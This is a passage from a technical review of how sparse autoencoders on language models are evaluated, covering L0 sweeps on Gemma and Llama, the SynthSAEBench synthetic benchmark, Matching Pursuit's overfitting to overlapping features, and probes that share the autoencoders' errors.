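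Superposition also weakens the signal, because the true features already overlap. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0166. If every latent contained a shared component of $\gamma = 0.1$, the average would rise only to about 0.0185. That change is detectable in an average over hundreds of millions of pairs, but the shared component has to exceed about 0.14 before its effect on a typical pair is larger than the random overlap.

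A related measure, the $n$th decoder projection, uses activations as well. It projects each input onto every decoder direction, ranks the results across a batch, and takes the value at a rank where latents should be inactive. If the latents don't mix features, that value should be small.

### The sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents at a range of L0 values on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, using 500 million tokens from the Pile for each autoencoder. Sweeps on layer 12 of Gemma used a billion tokens and included JumpReLU autoencoders. They also ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few latents.

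Both measures rose steeply at low L0 in every sweep. The rise began near an L0 of 200, roughly where probes with 16 latents scored best. On layer 12 of Gemma, the projection measure for BatchTopK was lowest between 200 and 250. Most of the public autoencoders in the team's survey had an L0 below 100, so the team concluded that most commonly used autoencoders are too sparse.

The curves show when there are too few active latents more clearly than they show the best number. Llama's projection curve has a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On layer 5 of Gemma, the curve is almost flat above the elbow, and its minimum is somewhere in that flat stretch. The estimate of 200 for that layer is based on the elbow, although the argument from the toy model concerns the minimum. For JumpReLU on layer 12, a clear minimum appeared only when $n$ was about half the number of latents.

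The match with probing is also approximate. On layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ agreed better with probes that used one latent than with probes that used 16, while the projection measure agreed better with the 16-latent probes. $c_{\text{dec}}$ also put the best L0 for BatchTopK slightly below that for JumpReLU, whereas the projection measure put them close together. The team did not know whether these differences meant anything. Chanin later found that with 16 latents, the best-scoring of four similar autoencoders changed with the training seed, so the exact position of a probing peak deserves little weight. These caveats cast little doubt on the sharp deterioration at very low L0.

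### Other reasons for the same curves

Probing can be poor at low L0 even when no directions are mixed. In the 50-feature model, a correct dictionary limited to an L0 of 5 can represent only five of every 11 active features. Its latents would have a precision of 1 but an average recall of about 0.45, for an F1 of about 0.62. The same problem would occur when probing a language model if a concept's latent had the right direction but didn't fire because stronger latents filled the limit. The probing peak therefore supports the claim that a very low L0 makes latents less useful, but not the claim that mixed directions are the reason.

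The rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ is closer to the predicted effect, since omitted firings alone would not change the decoder. But absorption could also cause it, because two child latents that each point halfway between their own feature and a common parent have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Chanin and colleagues had already found more absorption in sparser dictionaries on Gemma. Latents for combinations such as "blue square" and "blue circle" would also share a component, and a tighter limit on firings makes the autoencoder more likely to learn them.

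The language model's own features may also have similar directions. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes high cosine similarity between decoder directions to the strong contextual correlations in language-model activations. If related features have similar directions, an accurate dictionary will have a raised $c_{\text{dec}}$, and the dictionary with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ may not be the most accurate. This could explain a high $c_{\text{dec}}$ at every L0, but it would explain the steep rise at low L0 only if sparser autoencoders also select more closely related features.

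### A language model may have no single true L0

In the toy model, strengths cluster around 1, so it is clear whether a feature is active. If strengths in a language model range continuously down to zero, the number of active features depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. A commenter on *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what the goal should be if a model has almost infinitely many features of decreasing importance, but later withdrew the question because it was about width. One of the post's authors replied that only a small number would "hopefully" be active on any given input, but nobody has established that number for a real model.

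The best L0 probably depends on width too. A narrower dictionary has no latents for many of the rarer features, so fewer of the features active on an input have a latent that should fire. The survey compares public dictionaries with a target L0 of 200 to 250, which was found for 32,768 latents on one layer of Gemma and may not transfer to other widths, layers or models. Many of the public dictionaries may well be too sparse even so.

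Latents in the same dictionary may need different values of L0. On layer 12 of Gemma, the team plotted the projections of inputs onto decoder directions at four values of L0. The projections spread widely around zero at 10 and 2,000, which the team read as a sign of mixing. The spread was much narrower at 200 and narrower still at 750, but at 750 there was also a separate hump of large projections. The team suspects that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, and that JumpReLU works better at high L0 because each latent has its own threshold.

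The appropriate number of active latents also varies between inputs. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is and allows more latents on complex ones. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number for each input during training, and that number closely follows the input's complexity. An average is still meaningful, since BatchTopK already varies the count within a fixed average. But the right average depends on the texts, so an L0 that suits the Pile might be wrong for a collection of short, simple sentences.

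### From an average to a single latent

Because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is an average, it doesn't show whether mixing is spread evenly across latents or concentrated in a few. If the underlying features are at right angles, a value of 0.01 could mean that every latent contains a shared component of 0.1, a tilt of about 6 degrees that would rarely matter. It could also mean that one latent in seven contains a shared component of 0.7, a tilt of 44 degrees, while the rest match their features exactly. A researcher who relies on one latent would want to know which case applies and, in the second, whether that latent is affected. A badly mixed latent can even leave $c_{\text{dec}}$ unchanged if no other latent contains the feature it has picked up.

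The measure also omits the encoder, so it can't detect when a latent has the right decoder direction but almost never fires because other latents fill the top $K$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this problem.

The toy model more specifically predicts that, as L0 falls, a latent should tilt towards features that often occur with its own and away from features that seldom do. The sweeps did not test this because $c_{\text{dec}}$ discards signs. Researchers could match latents between a dictionary trained at an L0 of 200 and one trained at 20, then compare each latent's change in direction with how often it fires together with others. Absorption and combined latents could explain tilts towards other features but would not obviously explain tilts away from them.

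No other team seems to have published a replication of the L0 sweeps or a direct challenge to them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two independent groups who also found that low-L0 autoencoders do worse on practical tasks, but those findings don't establish that mixed feature directions are the cause. Some uses may not be sensitive to L0 at all. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) ranked the effects of script, wording, language and meaning using public dictionaries for Gemma 3, and the order stayed the same when the researchers replaced low-L0 dictionaries with high-L0 ones. They did not examine whether any decoder direction was mixed.

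## Large synthetic dictionaries: missed features and overfitting to overlap

Most of the toy models so far had between two and 50 planted features, at or near right angles to each other. A failure that depends on a careful arrangement of four features might disappear among thousands. Two studies from 2026 planted features on a much larger scale. Autoencoders failed in both, but the designs that failed worst differed between the studies.

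### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine conditions that researchers had previously examined one at a time in toy models. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, or about 21 features per dimension. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them apart. They still overlap, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour.

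Two thirds of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels of descendants, with four children per parent, for a total of 85 features. A child can fire only with its parent, only one of four siblings can fire at a time, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. Base probabilities are heavily skewed, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. On average, 34 features fire on each input.

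The generator draws one Gaussian number per feature, as described earlier, and a feature fires when its number is high enough. Storing a separate correlation for each of 134 million pairs would be impractical, so the generator derives them all from 25 shared factors:

$$g_i = \sum_{k=1}^{25} F_{ik}\,\epsilon_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\,\eta_i$$

Here the $\epsilon_k$ are random numbers shared by all features, $\eta_i$ is a random number specific to feature $i$, and $\delta_i$ keeps the variance at 1. Two features with similar weights $F$ tend to fire together. The weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation between two of the Gaussian numbers is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. At +0.05, two features that each fire on 1% of inputs fire together about 1.4 times as often as they would by chance. Nearly all of the strong dependence between features in the benchmark therefore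 comes from the hierarchy.

The autoencoders deliberately have too few latents (4,096) to represent every feature. If they learn the 4,096 most common features, as Chanin assumed when he used the benchmark to audit evaluation metrics, they cover the upper levels of every tree but only 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the lowest level. Some parent features then have children with their own latents and others don't, so absorption and hedging can both occur.

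### What the autoencoders recover

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published results for an L0 of 25 are averages over five training runs, which barely differed. On average, about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active per input.

| Design | Latent F1 | MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
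| Standard L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Matryoshka autoencoders match the planted features best but reconstruct worse than every other design except L1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true record of when it fired. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. Overlap therefore doesn't prevent a linear classifier from detecting these features, although the probes were trained with labels that the autoencoders lacked.

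Absorption seems to cause part of the shortfall in F1. At an L0 of 20, F1 rises to about 0.82 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, while Matryoshka slips to 0.86. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better scores below the true L0 to absorption. Presumably, absorption reduces the number of activations an autoencoder needs, so one allowed 25 has some left over that fire wrongly. This is an inference from overall scores. Absorbed cases could be counted directly from the record of when planted features fire, but the published results don't include a count.

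The evidence for hedging is more direct. One of the benchmark's creators, commenting on his post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, describes training a decoder with 4,096 directions on the planted features' true activations. Even with this perfect encoder, MCC reached only about 0.87, a typical tilt of about 30 degrees. Neither the encoder nor a sparsity penalty can explain this error. With three quarters of the features missing, squared error alone pulls the learned directions away from the true ones, as it did with two features and one latent. Matryoshka's MCC of 0.79 is therefore closer to the practical limit than it looks.

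F1 has no such low limit. In work reported in the same post, the creator had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI system, improve the autoencoder in a loop of experiments, which raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84 within about two days. A commenter's agents reached an F1 of 0.989, above the supervised probes, by dropping each active latent that the reconstruction didn't need. So the poor F1 of the standard designs is not an unavoidable result of having too few latents. However, the creator suspects that some of the gain comes from tuning to this one synthetic data set.

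### Matching Pursuit and overlapping features

Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction in the table and the worst F1. Costa, Fel and colleagues proposed the design in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) because some representations seemed to contain hierarchical and nonlinear features that ordinary autoencoders aren't built to represent. The benchmark contains many hierarchies, so one might have expected Matching Pursuit to do well.

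To find out what goes wrong, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the dimension of the space from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, every design except Matching Pursuit explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell, because it was using the overlap to reconstruct activations without identifying the features that produced them.

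This may happen because the design chooses each latent after the first to fit the remainder of the input, including any errors left by earlier picks. The more crowded the space, the better some latent will fit those errors by chance. Suppose the remainder is an arbitrary vector and the dictionary contains 4,096 random directions. The closest direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with the remainder in 1,536 dimensions and about 0.23 in 256. Subtracting it removes roughly 1% of the remainder's squared length in the first case and 5% in the second, whether or not the matching feature is present. A trained dictionary isn't random, so this is only a sketch, but it predicts the right trend.

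Claude's improved autoencoder is a second example. Its encoder refines an initial estimate over a few steps. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports that with more than three steps, the explained variance went up but the latents no longer tracked the planted features well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this kind of overfitting is why simple linear encoders have been so hard to beat, even though a better encoder should help in theory.

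Evidence from a language model shows the same pattern but doesn't establish its cause. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin had already compared the designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries with about 32,000 latents. At L0 values of about 85 and 265, Matching Pursuit reconstructed better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. It did worse on a set of more than 140 probing tasks, whether the probe used one latent or 16, and had much higher absorption scores. Chanin warned that this was not a rigorous analysis.

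His explanation at the time was absorption, which also improves reconstruction at a given L0. Overfitting to overlap would produce the same results, and the two may well occur together. In the synthetic data, overlap could be identified as the cause by changing the dimension and holding everything else fixed, but nobody can do that to Gemma. One possible test is to compare latents that Matching Pursuit picks early with those it picks late. If late picks mostly fit what earlier picks left over, a given latent should be a poorer detector on inputs where it is picked late than on inputs where it is picked early. Absorption wouldn't obviously cause that difference. Researchers could check the prediction first on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known.

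### Three designs that miss nearly everything

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They chose this ratio of 32 features per dimension because dictionaries for language models often have at least that many latents per dimension, whereas earlier toy studies typically used about two. The feature directions are random, the features fire independently, and an average of 20 are active at once. The autoencoders' settings matched the planted data, with 3,200 latents, one per feature, and a target L0 of 20.

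In the first data set, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none and BatchTopK found only three. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every input, which leaves training less freedom to find other solutions. This result is compatible with the theorem that the correct dictionary is unstable under plain TopK. The theorem covers features at right angles and shows that directions tilt, but not how far, and a cosine threshold of 0.8 allows a tilt of up to 37 degrees.

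In the second data set, feature frequencies ranged from about 6% to one input in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages give every feature equal weight, whether it fires on one input in 20 or one in 200,000. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If the recovered features are the most common ones, TopK misses very few of the firings on an average input, while the other three designs miss almost half. The raw percentages are more relevant to a researcher looking for rare features, such as signs of a model's unusual behaviour.

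### Is this a fair test?

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features are correlated, but argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. In one respect theirs is already extreme. The theory of sparse recovery has a rule of thumb for how many dimensions are needed to work out which $k$ of $N$ known directions were added together:

$$D \gtrsim k \ln(N/k)$$

The rule gives an order of magnitude, and its constant factor is closer to 2 than to 1 for random directions and the standard method, which minimises the L1 norm. We can compare the number of dimensions it requires with the number available, and also consider the typical interference $\sqrt{k/D}$, which is the amount that $k$ active features of strength 1 add to the reading of an unrelated feature.

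| Setting | Dimensions | Features | Active | $k\ln(N/k)$ | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 0.45 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, if it has a million features | 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1,703 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, if it has a billion features | 2,304 | 1,000,000,000 | 200 | 3,085 | 0.29 |

The 100-dimensional data is right at the rule's minimum number of dimensions, and well below it if the constant is 2. Projecting an activation onto each feature's direction gives a value of about 1 for an active feature of strength 1, but interference gives roughly 40 inactive features a higher value. In SynthSAEBench, only about one input in 60 would have any inactive feature with a value that high. Part of the failure in the smaller space may therefore come from crowding rather than a defect in the autoencoders.

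TopK learned nearly all the directions from the equally common features, so the data contained enough information about them, and crowding can't fully explain why three other designs failed. The rule applies to finding the active features on one input when the directions are already known. Learning the directions is a different problem because training can average over millions of inputs.

It is also unclear whether Gemma is less crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.15 is about what a billion random features would have in a space of roughly 2,000 dimensions. This suggests the benchmark is realistic, but the estimate ignores how many features fire at once. The table's value of 200 for that number is the L0 at which measures of mixing levelled off in Gemma, and it could be too high or too low. Gemma would fall short of the rule by more than the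 100-dimensional data does if it has a billion features, but would lie between the two synthetic settings if it has a million. Which study is the better guide depends on how many features Gemma has and how many fire at once, and nobody has measured either.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, scoring each by the average cosine between a planted feature and the most similar latent. At 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka came last on the data set where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best, evidently because of differences in setup. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. With 100 active latents, TopK reached 0.83. No dictionary of 3,200 or 4,096 latents could average that over all 16,384 features, so either the width or the averaging must differ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also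 didn't include plain TopK, and they gave their Matryoshka autoencoders a modified auxiliary loss that revives inactive latents.

### Features that shrink or vanish

All these recovery scores measure directions, but overlap between features can also make a latent's output wrong when its direction is right. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share the same directions, with no biases and no L1 penalty. It assumes that overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. It proves that the planted directions are the best dictionary in this setting, but even with that dictionary, the latents' activations can differ from the true feature strengths.

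Take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. Their strengths on one input are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Before ReLU, the three latents read

$$0.7 - 0.25 - 0.15 = 0.3, \qquad 0.5 - 0.35 - 0.15 = 0, \qquad 0.3 - 0.35 - 0.25 = -0.3$$

After ReLU, the outputs are 0.3, 0 and 0, so the first feature has shrunk by more than half and the other two are lost. If the first feature fires alone at 0.7, the other two latents are at −0.35, ReLU sets them to zero, and the output is exactly right. Cui and colleagues prove more generally that recovery becomes exact as features become so rare that almost no two fire together.

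The autoencoder causes only part of this loss. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. No method could distinguish the two sets of strengths from the activation alone. The rest of the loss, the drop from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0, comes from the encoder.

The theorem also seems to overstate how well the correct dictionary performs. Cui and colleagues state that it is still optimal when the autoencoder has more latents than planted features. But a ReLU autoencoder of this kind can reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly with four latents, along the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes. The three planted directions cannot do this, since in the example they reconstruct $(0.17, 0.3)$ as $(0, 0.3)$. When several features are active together, the loss can therefore be lower for directions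 that match few or none of the planted features, which is a worse failure than shrinkage.

The numbers are drastic because three features share two dimensions. In SynthSAEBench, a typical pair of features has a cosine of a few hundredths, positive about as often as negative, so interference adds to some readings and subtracts from others. Whether features vanish in a language model depends on how the model arranges them, and the example is relevant if related features sit in tight groups and fire together. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to entries of the activation that mix many features. They report more interpretable latents as a result, but this doesn't establish that features had been vanishing before.

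### What reproduced patterns can validate

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is informative about language models because it reproduces five patterns already seen there:

- Matryoshka autoencoders do well on measures of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit does the reverse.
- Latents classify worse than supervised probes.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
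- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

They conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models.

A match between synthetic and language-model results is weaker evidence if other data would easily have produced it. Recall tends to rise and precision to fall when a detector fires more often, and supervised classifiers usually beat unsupervised ones on the labels they were trained for. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both keep the latents that exceed a threshold, so similar results from them would be unsurprising on any data. The two patterns involving Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are better evidence because they reverse the ranking by reconstruction. But the designers already knew the language-model results and had deliberately included hierarchies, which Matryoshka autoencoders handle well.

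The same pattern can also have different causes. Latents might classify poorly in SynthSAEBench because the dictionary is too narrow, and in Gemma because the labelled concepts aren't single features of the model. Matching Pursuit might overfit to overlap in SynthSAEBench and absorb features in Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues reproduced another familiar pattern, good reconstruction with doubtful latents, using data with no correlations or hierarchy. The two data sets can't both be accurate models of Gemma, even though both reproduce patterns seen in it.

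Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength and rank of the correlations, the firing frequencies, the spread of feature strengths and the depth of the hierarchy. Matryoshka autoencoders generally had the best latent quality and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction, although standard L1 autoencoders had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely. The comparison between designs is more convincing because this pattern held across nearly all the settings. For the same reason, finding the pattern in a language model gives little evidence about which settings resemble that model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right settings and that real models may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

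They also conclude, without support from the results, that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the assumption that features are linear. Their reason is that autoencoders fail on the benchmark even when every feature is a linear direction. This shows that autoencoders can fail without nonlinear features, but a language model could also have nonlinear features, and those could cause some or most of the failures there.

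Confirming a previously untested prediction about language models would be stronger evidence than any of the five patterns. One such prediction is that Claude's improved autoencoder, which does much better on SynthSAEBench, should also do better on Gemma. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports mixed results so far. The new encoder seemed to break on language models at the setting that worked best on the synthetic data, and at gentler settings its creator couldn't distinguish any improvement from noise in the metrics. He estimates that testing a single change properly can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing, because it takes several training runs at several values of L0.

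## Probes and labelled concepts as substitutes for ground truth

Instead of using synthetic data, researchers can keep the language model's real activations and label the inputs. A researcher who knows which sentences are in French can check whether a latent fires on all of them, and can train a probe to estimate the direction in which the model represents French. The first-letter study did this with spelling, and other researchers have done it with news topics, people's names and positions in board games. But labels describe the input rather than the model's features, and a probe trained on them can have some of the same errors as the autoencoder.

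### Sparse probing on 113 data sets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a large study of sparse probing, the few-latent test that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used in their L0 sweeps. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they took the activation at the last token, encoded it with a Gemma Scope autoencoder, and kept the $k$ latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on those latents alone, usually with $k$ = 16 or 128.

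They compared these classifiers with five standard methods trained on the full activation. To avoid choosing the best method after seeing the test results, they selected the method that did best on validation data for each task, then tested it on new examples. Adding the autoencoder classifiers to the options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement when training data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. Dictionary width made little difference, but a higher L0 gave better classifiers, as it did in the L0 sweeps on Gemma-2-2B.

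These results are weak evidence about which failure is responsible. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a classifier only a slight advantage over the full activation, which contains the same information. Individual latents are more informative. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and latent 122774 did this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one.

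Judged by its label, the latent clearly fails to fire on inputs where it should. Absorption could be the cause if another latent, such as one for French furniture vocabulary, carries the living-room direction on those inputs, but the researchers did not look for one. Gemma might also represent the English phrase separately from the concept, in which case the latent is correct and the label is too broad.

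Labels can also be wrong. On a standard test of grammaticality, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that the data set labelled as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent matched the new judgements more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. Someone scoring the latent against the original labels would have counted many of its correct firings as errors.

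### A supervised dictionary for names and positions

A more ambitious approach is to build a whole dictionary from labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using a task that GPT-2 Small performs well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the model that solve this task and the information they use: the repeated name (John), the other name (Mary), and which of the two comes first.

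These three attributes describe every prompt. For each value of each attribute, such as "the repeated name is John", the researchers averaged the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. This gave one direction per value. They could then approximate any prompt's activation by adding the directions for its three values to the overall average.

To check that the supervised dictionary reflects what the model uses, they edited activations. Changing the repeated name from John to Tom, for example, means subtracting one direction and adding another. For comparison, they ran the model on a prompt that contained the new value and copied the activation from that run. The copied activation gives a known correct outcome, so nobody needs to know the true feature directions. The supervised edits led to the same predicted word as the copied activations more than 80%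 of the time.

The test was easier for the autoencoders because their latents did not have to match the three attributes. For each prompt, a search program chose latents to remove and add to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. Autoencoders trained only on prompts of this kind could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the non-repeated name, with up to six changes. Those trained on general web text often needed 32 or more, and some of their edits replaced nearly the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders extensively, so better training might narrow the gap.

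The supervised dictionary has no directions for combinations such as "Mary and first position", yet its edits work well. A dictionary built from a more expressive set of attributes approximated the same features. These results suggest that the model mostly adds the three attributes together in this task, so a latent for one name in one position would probably be spurious.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

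Comparing the two kinds of dictionary revealed a failure that the toy models in earlier sections had not shown. One attention head in the last stage of the task uses both names to decide which earlier word to copy. Removing either name from its input has about the same effect on the model's answer. The autoencoders consistently learned latents for individual non-repeated names at this point in the model, but for few of the repeated ones, a failure Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. A wide search over dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties gave the same result.

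The supervised directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers subtracted part of the other name's direction from every activation and trained new autoencoders. The more they subtracted, the more latents appeared for repeated names, although that part of the activation had not changed. They also reproduced the pattern in a toy model with random directions of matching lengths. Squared error may explain some of the effect, since it magnifies small differences in length. Leaving out a feature of length 0.9 adds 19% less squared error than leaving out one of length 1.

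This is stronger causal evidence than most of the language-model results so far, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in real activations and observed the effect. This required the supervised directions. The result is also a reason to be cautious about rare-feature arguments such as Till's, because a feature can lose its latent by being slightly weaker than another, even if both are equally common and the model relies on both.

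The second failure, over-splitting, concerns the order of the names, which has only two values. The autoencoders often used ten or more latents for it. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same name order, and these sets overlapped little and had no clear meaning. Similar latents appeared when the researchers changed the random seed or the training data, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

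A toy model again suggests that the loss encourages splitting. Makelov and colleagues generated points from two round clouds, which an ideal autoencoder would represent with one latent each. They found that a suitable random initialisation with enough latents has a lower loss than the ideal solution, for any L1 coefficient and any amount of data. Splitting could therefore be common wherever a feature's strength and surroundings vary. They caution that a two-valued attribute might not be part of the best sparse description of the model, in which case "failure" would be the wrong word. But the supervised dictionary shows that two directions are enough to control the attribute.

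### Board positions in Othello and chess

Games avoid the problem of unreliable labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) evaluated autoencoders on Othello and chess models. These models read a game as a list of moves, and a simple program can work out the position after each one. Researchers can therefore label every move with facts such as "there is a knight on f3", or any combination of them, without judgement calls.

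Board games are well suited to finding missed firings. If a latent for the knight on f3 stays off whenever a white pawn stands on e4, the labels will show the missed firings. The labels also make it easy to check whether a latent fires for a single piece or only for a particular arrangement of several.

Even exact labels may not match the model's features. For example, a board-game model might store whether a piece belongs to the player about to move instead of whether it is black or white. A latent that correctly represents the first would look unreliable when scored on the second. Results from a game model also don't show how often the same failure occurs in a model of ordinary text, where concepts are less clear-cut and far more numerous.

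### How a probe can share the autoencoder's error

The studies above mostly measure when latents fire, but hedging and low L0 distort the latents' directions. Detecting this distortion requires an independent estimate of the correct direction. A probe is the obvious candidate, but correlations between features affect a simple probe in much the same way as they affect an autoencoder. The following derivation does not come from any of the studies cited here.

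Suppose two features are at right angles and fire at strength 1. The simplest probe for $f_1$ is the difference in means, the average activation when $f_1$ is present minus the average when it is absent. The constant offset cancels, and $f_1$ contributes its full direction. Feature $f_2$ contributes to each average in proportion to how often it occurs there, so the result is

$$\Delta = f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\, f_2$$

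If $f_2$ occurs in 20% of inputs with $f_1$ and 10% of those without it, the probe is $f_1 + 0.1f_2$, which points about 6 degrees away from $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues used these probabilities for positively correlated features in their hedging experiments. By the earlier covariance calculation, the best single latent also tilts toward $f_2$, by 13 degrees. A researcher who compared the latent with the probe would measure a tilt of only 7 degrees.

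The problem is worse when $f_2$ is a child of $f_1$. If $f_2$ is active 20% of the time when $f_1$ is active and never otherwise, the probe tilts away from $f_1$ by 11 degrees and the latent by 14, so they differ by less than 3 degrees. Measured against the probe, the latent would appear almost perfect because the probe shares most of its error.

The error disappears if $f_2$ is equally common in both groups. If 10% of the examples in each group contain $f_2$, for instance, the bracket is zero and the probe points exactly along $f_1$. In a hierarchy, a child feature never occurs without its parent, so a probe for the parent must leave out all examples with the child. For a child probe, the negative examples must all contain the parent. To find the direction for golden retrievers, for example, a researcher would compare them with other dogs.

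The choice of tasks has the same effect. Makelov and colleagues could use simple averages because they generated prompts in which the three attributes were independent. For other data, they recommend linear regression on all the attributes at once, which separates correlated features if each one has a label.

Ordinary text contains many features that nobody has labelled, and each adds a term to the formula. If 100 such features, all at right angles, each occur 5 percentage points more often with $f_1$ than without it, their contributions have a combined length of 0.5. That tilts the probe by 27 degrees, although each feature alone would tilt it only slightly.

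Logistic regression behaves differently because it finds a direction that separates the groups and does not have to match their averages. In the two examples above, $f_1$ alone separates the groups perfectly. With noise-free data and almost no regularisation, logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap between the groups, which is $f_1$. Noise and stronger regularisation can add part of $f_2$ back to the direction, because $f_2$ then provides useful extra evidence.

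When the features overlap, logistic regression does not recover the direction the model writes. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a cosine of 0.3. The best classifier avoids responding to $f_2$ by using $f_1 - 0.3f_2$, which is 17 degrees from $f_1$. This direction is suited to detecting $f_1$, as an encoder does, so it should not be compared with a decoder direction. With balanced data, the difference in means would still give $f_1$.

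Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case of a probe and a latent sharing an error when telling ChatGPT's text from text written by people. One latent had an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. In this data set, the generated texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation. The probe and the latent agreed because both had learned a difference in how the data set was put together.

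### Do the standard tests track true recovery?

SAEBench uses tests of this kind to score a whole autoencoder. In his May 2026 audit, Chanin checked three of these tests on data with known planted features. He trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on SynthSAEBench, scored each one on artificial versions of the tests, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by MCC.

Sparse probing works as described above. Targeted probe perturbation trains one probe for each class in a group, such as four professions. It then removes the latents that contribute most to one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data where all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

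The table gives the rank correlation of each score with MCC, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The three columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 removed latents in the other two tests.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations partly outside the dictionary | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
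| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

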